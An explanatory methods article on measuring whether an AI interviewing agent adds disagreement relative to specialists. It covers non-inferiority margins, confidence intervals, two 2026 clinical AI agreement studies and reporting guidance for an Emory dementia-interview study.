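The specialists disagree on 150 of the 1,000 sets, or 15%. The agent disagrees with a given specialist on an average of 75 + 105 = 180, or 18%, which is 3 percentage points more. If the agent were interchangeable with the specialists, each of the three would be the odd one out equally often, and the agent would be alone in 75 sets instead of 105.

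Subtraction also removes some of the problems that affect an agent-specialist kappa on its own. If annotators sometimes misread transcripts, their mistakes add to both agent-specialist and specialist-specialist disagreement and largely cancel out. Changes in the patient also largely cancel out, but only if the two specialists' interviews are as far apart in time as the agent's and the specialist's. Two specialists who see a patient on the same morning would make a poor comparison for an agent whose interview took place three months earlier. Researchers should also randomise the order of all three interviews.

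Huiman Barnhart and colleagues express the comparison as a ratio, the coefficient of individual agreement. With the same figures, the ratio is 15 / 18 = 0.83, where 1 means the agent adds no disagreement. A ratio suits measurements whose units mean little to the reader. For symptoms, the difference is easier to interpret, because a ratio of 0.5 could mean 10% disagreement compared with 20%, or 1% compared with 2%.

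The extra disagreement can be negative. Suppose each specialist diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, with independent errors. Two specialists will agree on 82% of patients (0.9² + 0.1²), but an agent that was always right would agree with each of them on 90%. It is therefore a good sign if the agent agrees with specialists more than they agree with each other, unless it tends to make the same errors they do.

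### What an interchangeable agent can still get wrong

Passing the test means little if specialists agree barely more often than chance. Suppose half of patients have a symptom, and two specialists agree on whether it is present in 55% of all patients. An agent that labelled patients by tossing a coin would agree with each specialist on 50%, only 5 points less. Researchers should also set a minimum for agreement between specialists. If agreement on a symptom falls below it, the study can't use specialists' interviews to judge the agent on that symptom.

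An agent can also pass the test while making more harmful mistakes than a specialist would. If two specialists disagree on 15% of symptoms, each will on average miss 7.5% that the other finds. An agent that also disagreed with specialists on 15%, but only by missing symptoms, would pass despite missing twice as many as a second specialist. Studies should report the test alongside separate counts of missed and added symptoms, for both agent-specialist and specialist-specialist pairs.

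### Non-inferiority and its margin

Researchers need to decide how much extra disagreement is acceptable, and this limit is called the non-inferiority margin. The agent is non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the extra disagreement lies below the margin.

In the example, specialists agree with each other on 85% of labels, and the agent agrees with a specialist on 82%, so the extra disagreement is 3 percentage points. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the interval around the difference is plus or minus 6, which gives a range from −3 to 9. The estimate is below the margin, but the data are also compatible with 9 points of extra disagreement, so the study fails to show non-inferiority.

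The same interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. This means only that the study could not rule out a difference of zero, but many readers would take a truthful report of "no significant difference between the agent and specialists" to mean that they were equally good. Such a result is easier to obtain with a smaller study, because the interval is wider. With an interval of plus or minus 12 points, even 10 added points of disagreement would not be significant.

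| Interval for the extra disagreement | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 9 | No | Inconclusive |
| −2 to 4 | No | Non-inferior |
| 1 to 4 | Yes | Non-inferior, though slightly worse |
| 6 to 12 | Yes | Worse by more than the margin |

If the extra disagreement really is 3 points, the interval has to shrink from plus or minus 6 to less than plus or minus 2. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, that would take more than nine times as many patients. Improving the agent until it adds no disagreement would reduce the requirement to about one and a half times the current number, because an interval of just under plus or minus 5 would then be enough.

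Clinicians should set the margin before the study and express it in terms of patient care. On Emory's list of 21 core symptoms, a margin of 5 percentage points allows about one extra disagreement per patient. That may be acceptable if patients would otherwise wait more than a year for a memory clinic, but may not be if the agent replaces a specialist who is available next week. A clinic may also want a stricter margin for delusions or repeated falls than for irritability, although testing any margin for a rare symptom requires many patients.

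### Two studies that measured both kinds of agreement

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a method for rating how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Six clinicians, working in groups of three, rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and GPT-4o rated the same conversations with the same scoring guide. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 with GPT-4o added as another rater.

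Adding the model to a group of three clinicians dilutes its effect on overall agreement, because half of the pairs in the enlarged group are still pairs of clinicians. A more direct comparison can be reconstructed from the published counts. Clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings (17.0%), and the model disagreed with clinicians in 232 of 1,350 (17.2%), a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

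Bentley and colleagues give an interval for each alpha but not for the difference between them. Checking whether the two intervals overlap does not test that difference properly, because both alphas come from the same conversations. Resampling whole conversations and recalculating the difference each time would give the right interval. Bentley and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.81 between the model and the clinicians' majority rating. This should not be compared with the 0.77 among individual clinicians, because a majority vote removes some individual errors and is easier to agree with.

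The average also hides serious disagreements. When two clinicians differed, the most common mismatch was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Four language models tested as raters identified only 77% to 85% of the responses that a majority of clinicians rated as potentially harmful.

In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) studied Sentinel, an AI agent that decides how urgently a clinic should respond to blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients' homes. Most of the researchers work for AnsibleHealth, which developed Sentinel. Six clinicians judged 500 readings, with three judging each reading, on a four-level scale from "not an issue" to "emergency". Pairs of clinicians agreed on an average of 59.7% of readings, and the agent agreed with individual clinicians on 62.1%. The agent's agreement rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, but without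 an interval for that difference, it is unclear whether the agent really agreed with clinicians better than they agreed with each other.

When the clinicians judged 20 of their own readings a second time, they gave the same answer only 76% of the time on average, which is a low standard for consistency. An agent could match them and still be unreliable by the standards of a blood test.

Kim and colleagues also compared each clinician, and then the agent, with the other two clinicians who had judged the same reading. When those two agreed that a reading was an emergency, the third clinician agreed in 24 of 40 comparisons (60%) and the agent in 39 (97.5%). The counts imply that these comparisons came from only 24 readings, because a reading that all three clinicians called an emergency counted three times. The agent also called emergencies more often. Among the 467 readings with a majority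 verdict, it called 56 emergencies, while the clinicians' majority called 24. Two physicians later re-examined 17 of the agent's alarms that looked most excessive and rejected none after discussion, but they had read the agent's reasoning first.

The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror published in 2025, formalizes a similar comparison. At least three people label the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the language model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, with a small allowance because the model is cheaper. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

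Both 2026 studies tested judgement. In the VERA-MH study, the clinicians and the language model read the same conversations. Sentinel chose which parts of a patient's record to look up, which is closer to gathering a history, but it did not question anyone. Neither result shows that an agent and a specialist would elicit the same symptoms from a patient with dementia. The alternative annotator test has the same limitation, and it would require three specialist interviews per patient, which is too many for most people with dementia. At Emory, the test would be better suited to deciding whether a language model could replace one of the people who label transcripts, since any number of annotators can read the same transcript.

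### What the Emory study would need

Breithaupt and colleagues had no second specialist interview, so they could not measure how much disagreement the agent added. In the first reconstructed table, the agent and the specialists disagreed on 15% of symptoms. The agent added no disagreement if two specialists would also have disagreed on 15%, but tripled it if they would have disagreed on only 5%. The kappa of 0.72 to 0.73 between the annotators can't substitute for a second interview, because the annotators read the same transcripts.

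If a second specialist interviewed each patient, many symptoms could not be compared because nobody raised them. Emory's specialists reached a clear finding on only 35% of the listed symptoms. If two specialists chose their questions independently, both would reach a clear finding on about 12%, or four symptoms per patient. Their choices would probably overlap more than that, but the overlap would favour obvious symptoms, on which specialists are likely to agree. The agent would face an unfairly high standard if its own figure included harder symptoms. Researchers can avoid this by having both specialists finish with the same checklist, and by calculating disagreement between the specialists, and between the agent and a specialist, from symptoms on which all three interviews gave a clear answer.

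A randomly chosen subgroup of patients could see a second specialist, while the rest contribute only to the figure for agent-specialist agreement. This spares most patients a third interview, but the smaller group will limit the precision of the comparison.

### What to report

Three reporting guidelines cover parts of such a study. Researchers following GRRAS (Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, 2011) describe the raters, how they were chosen, whether they worked independently and how precise the estimates are. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies that measure an AI system's diagnostic accuracy against a reference standard, so it applies to sensitivity and specificity. CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, 2025) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The Emory agent doesn't give advice, but CHART's items on reporting the exact model and prompts are just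 as relevant to an interviewer, because changing either could change what patients disclose.

None of the three was designed for comparing an AI interview with separate specialist interviews. A report on such a comparison should also state:

- how many specialists took part, which patients each one saw, and whether any patient saw two
- whether agreement between specialists comes from separate interviews, a shared interview or a recording
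- the order of the interviews and the time between them, for agent-specialist and specialist-specialist pairs separately
- how many symptoms each comparison includes, and how many it loses because an interview gave no clear answer
- the non-inferiority margin, who chose it, and whether they did so before seeing the results
- the extra disagreement with its confidence interval, and the numbers of missed and added symptoms

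If a study had no second specialist, its abstract should say so wherever it compares the agent with specialists. "Agreed with one specialist on 85% of symptoms that both interviews settled" accurately describes the first Emory result.
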